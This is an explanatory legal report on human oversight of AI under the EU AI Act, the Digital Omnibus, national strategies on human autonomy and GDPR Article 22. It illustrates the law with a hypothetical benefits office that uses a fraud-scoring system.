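# Human autonomy and human oversight of AI in national law and strategy, within and beyond the EU AI Act

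## What the AI Act already requires of human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of a running AI system by people who can understand it, override it and stop it. Lawmakers became interested in it as companies and public bodies began using software to rank job applicants, price loans and check welfare claims, where a wrong output can deprive someone of a job or a month's income. The main European Union law on the subject is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its oversight duties start to apply only in December 2027. Member states also have their own policies and laws, some much older than the Act. Many of the policy papers start from the wider idea of human autonomy, which is roughly a person's ability to decide for themselves. How much these national texts add depends on what the Act already requires.

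### Strategy, statute, regulation, directive

Official commitments to human control of AI appear in documents with very different legal force. A national AI strategy is a policy paper that sets out a government's aims, sometimes with funding, but a citizen usually cannot sue a ministry for departing from it. A statute is a law passed by a parliament, and authorities and courts must apply it.

An EU regulation binds companies and public offices in every member state without national parliaments having to copy it into national law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and ends with the standard formula for such laws: "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". An EU directive obliges member states to reach a result but leaves the means to them, so each passes its own law and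 the laws differ. In data protection, a directive covers police work, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most other handling of personal data.

Member states have to name the authorities that enforce the AI Act and set the penalties, which they do in implementing laws. These laws need not mention human oversight, because the Act's oversight articles apply directly. An oversight duty in a national statute may therefore restate the Act or go beyond it, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

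### Which systems need oversight, and who owes it

The Act classifies AI systems by risk. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems, which the Act does not regulate. The oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours must make clear that it is a machine, but the Act does not require anyone to supervise it.

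An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, or is itself the product, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. A system can also be high-risk because of its use, and Annex III to the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, names among them biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The other two are migration and the administration of justice.

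A benefits office that pays sickness benefit might buy a system that compares each new claim with past cases and scores it for suspected fraud. Claims that score above a threshold go to a case handler, and payment waits until the handler has looked at them.

The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classifies a system almost exactly like the office's as high-risk, even though a person takes over every flagged claim, because the flag determines which claims face further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The system's purpose of catching fraud doesn't exempt it. Annex III, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the Act, has an exception for detecting financial fraud in point 5(b), on credit scoring, but not in point 5(a), on public benefits.

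Article 6(3) exempts listed systems from the high-risk category if they perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. The European Commission's welfare examples include software that translates claims from a foreign language and software that summarises medical reports which the case handler must review anyway. A chatbot that tells the handler how old the claimant is also qualifies, but one that gives legal answers tailored to the claimant's case does not. However, *High risk AI systems*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. A fraud score built from personal data would almost certainly count as profiling. It could even be prohibited, since the Act bans certain forms of social scoring, which the Commission excludes from its welfare examples.

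The duties fall on the provider and the deployer. Article 3(3) of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, defines the provider as the body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. The deployer is the body that uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer.

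An office can be both deployer and provider. If it builds the scoring tool itself, or commissions one and runs it under its own name, it owes the provider's duties as well. An office that uses a general data-analysis tool to score claims can also take on those duties, because under Article 25 a body that turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. The Omnibus eased that position a little by requiring the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes, unless the original provider had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

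### Article 14: oversight as a matter of design

Article 14 is the Act's main provision on human oversight, and it deals chiefly with how providers build systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 1, a provider must design and develop a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Testing before launch is a separate duty and does not count as oversight. A fraud score that appears on a case handler's screen with no indication of what produced it would be hard to defend under this paragraph.

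Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from the system's intended use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, especially risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, on matters such as data quality and accuracy, have been met. In the benefits office, foreseeable misuse would surely include case handlers treating a high score as proof of fraud. Human autonomy is not among the aims. Article 14 uses the word "autonomy" only once, in paragraph 3, to refer to the autonomy of the AI system.

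That third paragraph requires oversight measures to fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the fraud score, a built-in measure might be a lock that prevents any suspension of payment until the handler has opened the file. A measure for the deployer might be an instruction that a second official re-examine a sample of rejected claims each month. The paragraph does not rank one type of measure above the other, although writing an instruction takes less work than building a lock.

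Paragraph 4 contains the most detail. The provider must deliver the system in such a form that the people who oversee it are able to do five things:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The case handler might need to know, for instance, that the score is unreliable for self-employed claimants.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The paragraph mentions in particular systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, which is what a fraud score does.
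- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 may mean that a claim looks more suspicious than 80 per cent of the others, which is a long way from an 80 per cent chance of fraud.
- Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. For the office, a safe state could be one in which claims go through as if no score existed.

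The provider must ensure all this only "as appropriate and proportionate". The list also covers only what people must be able to do. The handler must be able to override the score, but paragraph 4 does not oblige the handler to open any given claim, let alone disagree with the score. The wording on automation bias is especially mild. It requires only that people be able to stay aware of the tendency, and whether awareness makes them catch more errors has to be tested in experiments.

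Paragraph 5 is stricter but much narrower, since it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as a camera network that compares the faces of passers-by with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border guards are the most obvious users of such systems, so this exception may cover much of their use, and it lets a member state go below the Act's standard. The benefits office's score is not biometric, so a single case handler is enough under Article 14.

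### Article 26: what the deployer must do

A well-designed interface is of little use unless a qualified person is monitoring it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Each of these words could matter in the benefits office. A temporary worker in the first week would presumably lack the training. Authority could be lacking if a handler can confirm a fraud flag alone but needs a supervisor's signature to clear one. The handler may formally override the system but has an incentive to confirm the flag. "Support" might include enough time for each file, although the article sets no caseload, minimum number of overseers or time per decision.

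Paragraph 1 links the two articles by requiring deployers to take technical and organisational measures to use the system in accordance with the provider's instructions. The office must therefore organise the monthly second look that the software company wrote into its manual. Paragraph 3 lets the office arrange its own staff and resources for this as it chooses. It also preserves the office's other duties under EU or national law, which gives national legislators room to add requirements.

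The rest of the article sets duties that continue while the system is in use. The office must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the supplier and the supervisory authority. It must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Because the system assists in decisions about people, the office must also tell claimants that it is using the system on them. A different article requires many public deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

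Under Article 26, the claimant gets information but no right to have a human decide the claim. The closest right in EU law is in Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions and applies independently of the AI Act.

VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrotechnical association, describes the arrangement as design and information duties for the provider and operational duties for the deployer. In the benefits office, this division shows who is at fault for most failures. The software company is at fault if the screen conceals why the system flagged a claim, and the office is at fault if it allows ninety seconds per flagged claim. Fault is harder to assign when the company's manual prescribes a sensible check and the office performs it as a formality, because the company has identified a measure and the office has assigned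 a trained person, yet nobody may be catching errors.

### In the loop and on the loop

Debates about oversight often use the terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", which do not appear in Articles 14 and 26. A human is in the loop when no decision takes effect until that person acts. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene.

The benefits office could use its fraud score with a human in the loop or on the loop. With a case handler in the loop, a flagged claim is held and only the handler can refuse it. If a supervisor is on the loop instead, the system suspends suspicious payments overnight, and the next morning the supervisor sees a dashboard and can release individual payments or switch the system off. Combinations are common. In the office as first described, the handler is in the loop only for flagged claims. Unflagged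 claims are paid without human review, so the system also determines which claims the handler sees.

Article 14 is compatible with both arrangements. A supervisor on the loop can have the five abilities in paragraph 4, and the European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that itself generates the decision on whether an applicant is eligible for social benefits. The AI Act permits high-risk systems under conditions, so it does not in itself prevent an office from using software to decide claims, provided that competent people can monitor, override and stop the software.

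Paragraph 4 is more naturally read as allowing correction after the output has taken effect, because it lists reversing the output as an alternative to disregarding or overriding it. The phrase "in any particular situation" does seem to presuppose a person who considers each case before anything happens. But a supervisor can also reverse a suspension the next morning, when the claimant may already have missed a rent payment.

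Within the two articles, only the biometric rules put a person in the loop. One is the two-person check, and the other, in Article 26(10), covers searches of recorded material, such as footage that police examine after a crime. Law enforcement authorities may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of a biometric system used for such a search. Article 26(10) also expressly allows member states to pass more restrictive laws on these searches, and Article 14 has no such provision.

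### The Digital Omnibus and the dates that now apply

Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, the rules for systems like the fraud score would have applied from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council took its decision on 29 June, the presidents of both institutions signed the text on 8 July, and publication followed on 24 July. Parliament's record of the vote also gives 16 June and notes that its position corresponds to the final act (European Parliament, 2026). The Council's approval completes adoption in this procedure, so the EU adopted the Omnibus on 29 June. European Parliament Research gives 29 May, which looks like a slip for 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply.

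| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as scoring benefit claims | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The last row could matter most to the benefits office. A system that was on the market before the rules begin to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. According to the recitals, the first unit of a given type and model fixes the date for all later units. An office could therefore buy a fraud-scoring system in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to bring its use into line, if that model was first sold in 2027 and has not changed since.

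The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it amended Article 4. That article previously required providers and deployers of all AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This changes little for the person overseeing the fraud score, because Article 26 still requires competence and training. It matters more for colleagues who use AI outside the high-risk tier.

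The change could be greater for AI in regulated products. A new paragraph in Article 2 allows the Commission to limit the application of certain requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. For most purposes, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Neither change affects systems that are high-risk only because of a use listed in Annex III, such as the fraud score.

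Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that they only gave Brussels more time. Raposo objects that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could say the same of the changes to the oversight rules, since the duties for the listed uses are the same as in 2024 and apply sixteen months later than originally planned.

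### The missing standard

Article 14 requires that high-risk AI systems be designed so that people can effectively oversee them, but it does not define "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that it is still hard to set clear standards for when oversight is effective, or for when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough, and expects testing for compliance to be complex.

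The EU usually addresses this sort of vagueness with a harmonised standard, a technical document that translates a legal requirement into engineering terms. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Providers can prove compliance in other ways, but they then carry more of the burden themselves.

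That standard does not exist yet for oversight, and its number has changed. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, recorded an early version of prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard) that covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. In February 2026 VDE still named EN 18229-1 as the coming standard on oversight. But the May 2026 draft with that number, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is titled "Logging", and human oversight now has its own part, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft of prEN 18229-3 on 7 August 2026 for public comment until 7 October.

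The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) suggests how the drafters understand Article 14. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. In the benefits office, these might be a monthly audit of closed claims, a warning when the system suddenly flags far more claims from one district, and a supervisor who follows the scores in real time. All three put people on the loop. The headings mention human approval of each output only for remote biometric identification, where the draft provides for technical barriers against unreviewed matches and for the independence of the reviewers.

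The draft seems to go further than Article 14 on automation bias. It has a clause on testing for it, while the article refers only to awareness. Other clauses deal with overloaded overseers and with limits on the residual risk that a provider may leave to the deployer's measures. That last clause bears directly on whether a provider builds a safeguard into the system or instructs the deployer to apply one, but its heading does not show how strict the limits are.

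Even when finished, the standard would help the software company that supplies an AI system more than the office that uses it. *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body BSI's entry for the draft, describes it as intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Deployers will have to look to the Commission, because the Omnibus added Article 26 to the subjects on which it must issue guidelines.

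It is uncertain when the standard will be ready. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. According to European Parliament Research, CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and the delay became one of the official reasons for the Omnibus. The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, came only in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that it covers quality management at companies that provide high-risk systems. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed. DIN charges at least €105.20 for a copy of the oversight draft.

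In the meantime, providers have the text of Article 14 and any guidance from national authorities. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, is an early example. It uses the June 2024 text of the Act, which is still current for Article 14.

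## What national strategies mean by human autonomy

National strategies and charters often start from human autonomy, which Article 14 of the AI Act does not list among its aims. They use the phrase, and similar terms such as "human-centric", to mean at least four different things. A government can secure one of these while neglecting another, so the same promise can help a case handler a great deal without helping a claimant at all.

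### Four things called autonomy

For a citizen, autonomy is the freedom to form a view and act on it without coercion, deception or manipulation. A claimant who gives up a valid claim because an office's chatbot invented a deadline has lost some of this freedom, however closely the office supervises it.

For an official or a professional, autonomy is the freedom to depart from a machine's advice. A case handler has it if the law and the employer both allow them to clear, without penalty, a claim that the software flagged. Autonomy overlaps with discretion, an official's legal freedom to choose between outcomes. It is a little wider because even a handler who applies a fixed rule needs to be able to overrule software that has applied the rule wrongly.

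Human dignity is a status rather than an ability, so even a patient in a coma has it. An authority violates it by treating a person as a mere object. In 1969 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not forcibly register and catalogue a person's whole personality, because that would treat the person as a thing. With AI, the worry is that an authority might decide someone's case by processing their data without anyone listening to them.

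Strategic autonomy is the capacity of a state, or of the EU as a whole, to make its own choices in technology without depending on foreign companies or governments for chips, computing power or AI models. It can increase without making any individual freer. South Korea's 2016 plan had a similar aim when it proposed legal changes to limit the power of multinationals such as Google and Microsoft.

Suppose the benefits office replaces its fraud-scoring software with a system that a domestic company built and runs on servers inside the country. Case handlers may overrule any score, have time to do so, and often do. The state has strategic autonomy and the handlers have professional freedom. But the claimants' website also uses the score. Before any handler has opened the file, anyone with a high score sees a warning about prosecution and a large button for withdrawing the claim. Some people with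 valid claims get scared and withdraw them. The office has manipulated these people, and the handlers' freedom doesn't protect them because handlers never see the withdrawn claims. The office has arguably offended their dignity too, since it acted on a score without hearing them.

### The expert group's guidelines of 2019

Much of the shared European vocabulary comes from the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an independent expert group appointed by the European Commission presented on 8 April 2019. The voluntary guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, the first of which is "human agency and oversight". Under this requirement, AI systems should let people make informed decisions, and people should oversee the systems by being in the loop, on the loop or "in command".

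A human in command oversees the whole activity of a system, including its social and legal effects, and decides whether and when to use it. In the benefits office, this would be the director who can refuse to buy a fraud score. The expert group considered human intervention in every decision cycle often neither possible nor desirable, and asked for more testing and stricter governance where people can oversee less.

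"Agency and oversight" usually concerns two people, the claimant who needs the agency and the case handler who does the overseeing. The guidelines move quickly from agency to oversight. They state that AI systems should not unjustifiably "subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans", ask for design that leaves room for human choice, and conclude that this means "securing human oversight over work processes". That follows only if the overseer notices the manipulation and can stop it, and the handlers in the example cannot stop it.

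*Human Control over Automation* (Koulu, 2020) examines this reasoning in the guidelines and in two Commission papers from 2018 and 2019. Koulu, a legal scholar in Helsinki, uses a method from the policy researcher Carol Bacchi that starts from a proposed remedy and works backwards to the problem it presupposes. Here the remedy is human oversight, and the problem is a machine that acts by itself and threatens human autonomy. On Koulu's reading, people appear in the documents only as abstractions, either in control or at risk. The documents largely leave out the developers and the organisations that introduce the systems, although these groups make most of the choices that matter.

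Koulu's main objection is practical. The three documents took no account of earlier research on human–machine interaction, which had shown that people are often poor at monitoring automation. They also did not discuss what expertise an overseer needs or when the overseer should step in.

Part of this objection is out of date, because the AI Act mentions automation bias and requires deployers to choose overseers with competence, training and authority. A close reading of three texts also cannot show how companies or offices applied them. But Koulu was right to warn that documents without legal force could shape later law. The expert group's checklist for developers asked whether a system had a stop button or a procedure for aborting safely, and Article 14 now requires something very similar. The justification for oversight has changed, however, from protecting human autonomy in the guidelines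 to addressing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in Article 14.

### Article 7 of the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with a larger membership, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention has a separate article on autonomy, Article 7, which requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that respect "human dignity and individual autonomy" at every stage of an AI system's life. This requirement is legally binding only on states that ratify the treaty.

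The convention defines neither term. Article 2 uses "autonomy" for a property of AI systems, while Article 7 uses it for people. The preamble gives a better idea of the human sense, since it expresses concern about surveillance and censorship that erode privacy and individual autonomy. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) adds that Article 7 refers to two assumptions on which democracy depends: agency, the capacity to form an opinion and act on it, and influence, the capacity to affect decisions made on one's behalf. Both are capacities of citizens, so a case handler's freedom to overrule software would count only as a means to them.

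Unlike the 2019 guidelines, the convention also separates autonomy from oversight. Article 8, which also covers transparency, requires oversight suited to the context and risks, but does not specify that a human must carry it out. A state could therefore meet its oversight duty with an audit office and still fall short on autonomy if its welfare website pressured people into withdrawing valid claims.

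How much Article 7 requires is uncertain. The phrase "adopt or maintain" allows a state to rely on existing laws, and the Council of Europe explains that the drafters kept the principles general so that states could apply them flexibly. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to private bodies acting for them. For other companies, a state may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

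### What the national texts contain

*National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger, 2021) compares government strategies adopted before March 2021. It covers more than 30 states and two regional strategies, and draws on interviews with seven experts. Bradley and colleagues, who worked for Global Partners Digital and a centre at Stanford University, could not obtain authoritative English translations of four strategies, including those of Poland, Cyprus and Latvia.

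Most of the strategies mentioned human rights, but usually in passing. The review counted fifteen states that referred to privacy in their strategies or linked ethics documents, but only four that referred to the right to an effective remedy, which is what a wrongly refused claimant needs most. Three of those four, Denmark, Malta and the Netherlands, were EU members. The Dutch strategy covered four of the five groups of rights in the review's table, more than any other state's. Many strategies used the term "human-centric" but rarely defined it clearly.

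The review measured attention to human rights, which only partly overlaps with attention to autonomy. Bradley and colleagues note that human control of technology, a common theme in AI ethics, has a less obvious link to the human rights framework than privacy does. A strategy could therefore do badly in their comparison and still have a serious plan for keeping officials in charge of software.

The texts below range from policy papers to a constitution. The policy papers predate the AI Act, and most come from the first wave of national strategies, so they show how governments first understood the language of human autonomy but may not reflect their current plans.

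| Text | What the human-centred language refers to | Definition or duty |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, strategy (2018) | Steering the changes that AI brings to working life | Monitoring and consultation, no duty on users of AI |
| Finland, strategy (2019) | Trust, well-being and people's control over their data | Names the idea without defining it |
| Lithuania, strategy (2019) | Fundamental rights and technically reliable systems | Proposes an advisory ethics committee |
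| Estonia, strategy (2019–2021) | Keeping AI systems under watch while they run | Monitoring as a condition of public funding |
| Hungary, strategy (2020) | Left open | Promises a definition later |
| Spain, Charter of Digital Rights (2021) | Dignity, free choice and access to a human | States rights, but has no binding force |
| Bremen, constitution (1947) | The priority of people over machines | Binding, and allows parliament to restrict technology |

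Hungary's strategy, as quoted by Bradley and colleagues, was the most explicit about leaving the definition for later, announcing that a future ethics framework would involve "specifying what is meant by the term human-centred". Lithuania's strategy took the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines as the foundation for ethical principles in member states, which shows how directly national strategies adopted the guidelines' vocabulary.

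Finland's strategy used "human-centric" in several ways, sometimes as little more than a favourable adjective. Its projects, such as AuroraAI and MyData, were more concrete. AuroraAI was to predict events in a person's life, such as the birth of a child or the loss of a job, and point the person to suitable services in time. MyData would let people control all their personal data through a single platform. Together, the two projects come close to a policy on citizens' freedom to decide, because people could choose which data the predictions used. But even when people have consented to the use of their data, a service that predicts that someone will soon lose their job can still push them towards one training course and away from another.

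Estonia's strategy calls the country's AI systems "kratts", after a servant in Estonian folklore that its master builds from hay or household tools and that turns treacherous if left untended. The comparison fits the strategy's funding rule, which required publicly funded systems to be monitored throughout their life to check that they worked as intended and caused no unintended harm. However, it illustrates only the owner's control. In the stories the kratt often steals from the neighbours on its master's orders, so its obedience does not protect them. The strategy ran only until 2021, and Estonia's rules on which decisions a machine may take alone are in separate statutes.

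Spain's Charter of Digital Rights, which the government presented in July 2021, is the fullest of these texts on autonomy and covers three of the four meanings. It calls for an approach to AI centred on the person and on inalienable dignity. People may ask for human oversight and intervention, and may challenge automated decisions that affect them personally or financially. In dealings with public authorities, discretionary decisions are reserved for humans unless legislation provides for automated ones with adequate safeguards. A section on neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or influence brain activity, seeks to protect individual self-determination and freedom in decision-making. The charter is not a statute and, according to its introduction, has no binding force.

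The shortest and oldest provision is Article 12 of the constitution of Bremen, a German federal state, which declares that the human being stands above technology and machines. It dates from 1947, so it cannot have been written with software in mind. The article backs this declaration with a legal power. The state's parliament may, but need not, place the use of inventions and technical installations under public supervision, or restrict or ban it, to protect human personality and life in society. Federal and EU law take precedence over a state constitution, so Bremen could not rely on Article 12 to ban an AI system that the AI Act entitles a company to sell.

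### Does "human-centric" commit a government to anything?

Critics have long suspected that such language commits a government to nothing. The digital rights organisation Access Now objected to the expert group's emphasis on ethics for this reason in *Algorithmic accountability*. It feared that the emphasis would distract from turning the principles into enforceable law, and argued that people can write off the breach of an ethical principle as collateral damage but must respect human rights in all circumstances.

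Bradley and colleagues found three possible readings of "human-centric". It could mean that human rights come before everything else, that people remain involved at every stage of an AI process, or merely that policy should focus on people in some way. A benefits office that employs someone to approve every fraud score, without giving them time to read the files, keeps a human involved at every stage but does very little for claimants' rights. A government that had promised "human-centric AI" could defend this office as keeping its promise, just as it could defend one that heard every claimant in person, so the critics are right as long as the term remains undefined.

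It is fair to expect precision from these strategies, because they were often quite specific about research investment and the training of specialists. Some of the experts Bradley and colleagues interviewed suggested, more charitably, that European governments take human rights for granted as the basis of all policy. That is plausible for EU members, because the Charter of Fundamental Rights binds them whenever they apply EU law. The reviewers still considered the silence a problem, and an unstated assumption is of little use to an official who has to decide what a screen should show.

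Lawmakers later used the vocabulary, which is the best reply to the critics. Recital 27 of the AI Act recalls the 2019 guidelines and their seven principles, and describes human agency and oversight in terms of human dignity and personal autonomy. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Article 5 bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban protects part of citizens' autonomy without using the word. Italy's 2025 AI law explicitly requires respect for human autonomy and decision-making power, along with harm prevention and explainability. These requirements are close to three of the four ethical principles in the guidelines. The law repeats the reference to autonomy and decision-making power for officials who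 use AI.

This reply applies better to some terms than to others. The terms that changed the law mostly named things specific enough to check, such as the stop button and the ability to override an output. Article 1 of the AI Act also lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the Act's purposes, but the Act does not define "human-centric".

There is less evidence that courts have drawn on it. An article on the treaty, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that principles such as human dignity and individual autonomy can guide the development of human rights standards, but it does not show that any court has used the convention this way. The German judges of 1969 could protect people from being catalogued without an AI strategy because the constitution already protected dignity. Today, a Spanish claimant who wants a person to reconsider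 an automated refusal would do better to cite Article 22 of the GDPR than the charter, if the refusal counts as a solely automated decision.

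## What counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR protects a benefits claimant only if a machine alone decided the claim. That is often hard to establish, because officials usually handle part of the process. One may register the claim, another glance at the fraud score and a third sign the letter. EU law, national statutes and the courts differ on how much an official must do before the decision counts as a human one.

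### Article 22, step by step

Paragraph 1 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. So there must be a decision, automated processing alone must have produced it, and its effects must be significant. A refusal of sickness benefit has legal effects, and the GDPR's recitals give the automatic rejection of an online credit application as another example of a decision the right covers. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, so calculating a fraud score is automated processing.

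The legal effects need not be adverse. A 2016 directive uses that word in the corresponding rule for the police, but Article 22 does not. Read literally, Article 22 makes the benefits office's automatic payment of each unflagged claim a solely automated decision, even if a case handler reads every claim that might end in a refusal. Few people will sue over a payment, but the office still needs a legal ground for automating it.

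The EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it, even though the word "right" suggests that a claimant has to object first. The legal scholar Tristan Radtke, in a chapter of Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (2025), argues that Article 22 also gives individuals a right to have a human take the decision afresh. The wording does not make this clear, because the paragraph on safeguards addresses only the controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data.

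Paragraph 2 allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller. An online lender might rely on this.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A benefits office will nearly always need the exception for national law, because it has no contract with its claimants and someone who needs the money for rent is hardly free to refuse consent. National parliaments therefore have a good deal of influence, since they can authorise automated decisions in some fields and not others, and they write the safeguards.

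For decisions based on contract or consent, paragraph 3 gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. It does not mention decisions that a law authorises. Recital 71 recommends the same safeguards "in any case", but a recital is not binding by itself, so a claimant's access to a human may depend on the national statute. Paragraph 4 matters for sickness benefit because it prohibits a controller from basing such decisions on health data or other sensitive data unless the person explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both exceptions require safeguards.

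Radtke traces the idea behind Article 22 of the GDPR to a French provision of 1978. On this account, the article is mainly meant to protect human dignity, so that people are not treated as objects by a machine that nobody can understand or hold to account. Protecting people against decisions based on wrong data is a secondary purpose. That would explain why the article applies even to a system that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced.

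### Has the EU changed the article?

The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* dates the Commission's proposed amendment to 19 November 2025. The amendment is part of a second omnibus, which also covers cookies and the reporting of cyber incidents and is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that the EU adopted in June 2026.

According to Recital 38, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the Commission wanted the article to state that solely automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions, and to let a controller rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the same decision. Lenders would gain most, since it is hard to call automation necessary when a loan officer could read the application. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal moved the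 article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The member states appear to have resisted this part early on. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's draft apparently no longer contained the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with Parliament were still to come. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. On 17 November, the topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned. The original wording of Article 22 therefore remains in force.

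### How national laws draw the line

Most member states seem to have no general definition of an automated decision. *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) compared eleven legal systems, including those of the United Kingdom, the United States and China, and found that most lack one. Italy's 2025 AI law has an article on public administration but does not define the term. Italy relies mainly on case law, and the Netherlands on guidelines without legal force. *Automation of Processes in Public Administration in Selected Member States* (Jančát, 2025) surveyed eleven EU countries and found that the general procedure codes of Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Slovakia did not deal with automated procedures at all.

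A national definition cannot narrow Article 22 of the GDPR, which takes precedence over national law. It serves other purposes, such as determining whether a decision needs a signature or what the notice to the citizen must contain. It can also cover decisions about companies, which the GDPR does not protect.

Spain has the clearest general definition. Article 41 of Law 40/2015, as summarised by Ferrari Zumbini, covers any act that a public body performs entirely by electronic means in an administrative procedure, without the direct involvement of a public employee. The word "direct" matters because somebody always writes the rules and switches the system on, so a definition that excluded all human involvement would cover no acts.

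Germany's general procedure act, tax code and social code refer, in slightly different words, to acts that an authority issues entirely by automatic means. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, treat these phrases as legal definitions, while Ferrari Zumbini reads them only as limits on when such acts are lawful. Both sources contrast fully automated acts with those issued "with the help of" automatic equipment, which German law has recognised since 1976.

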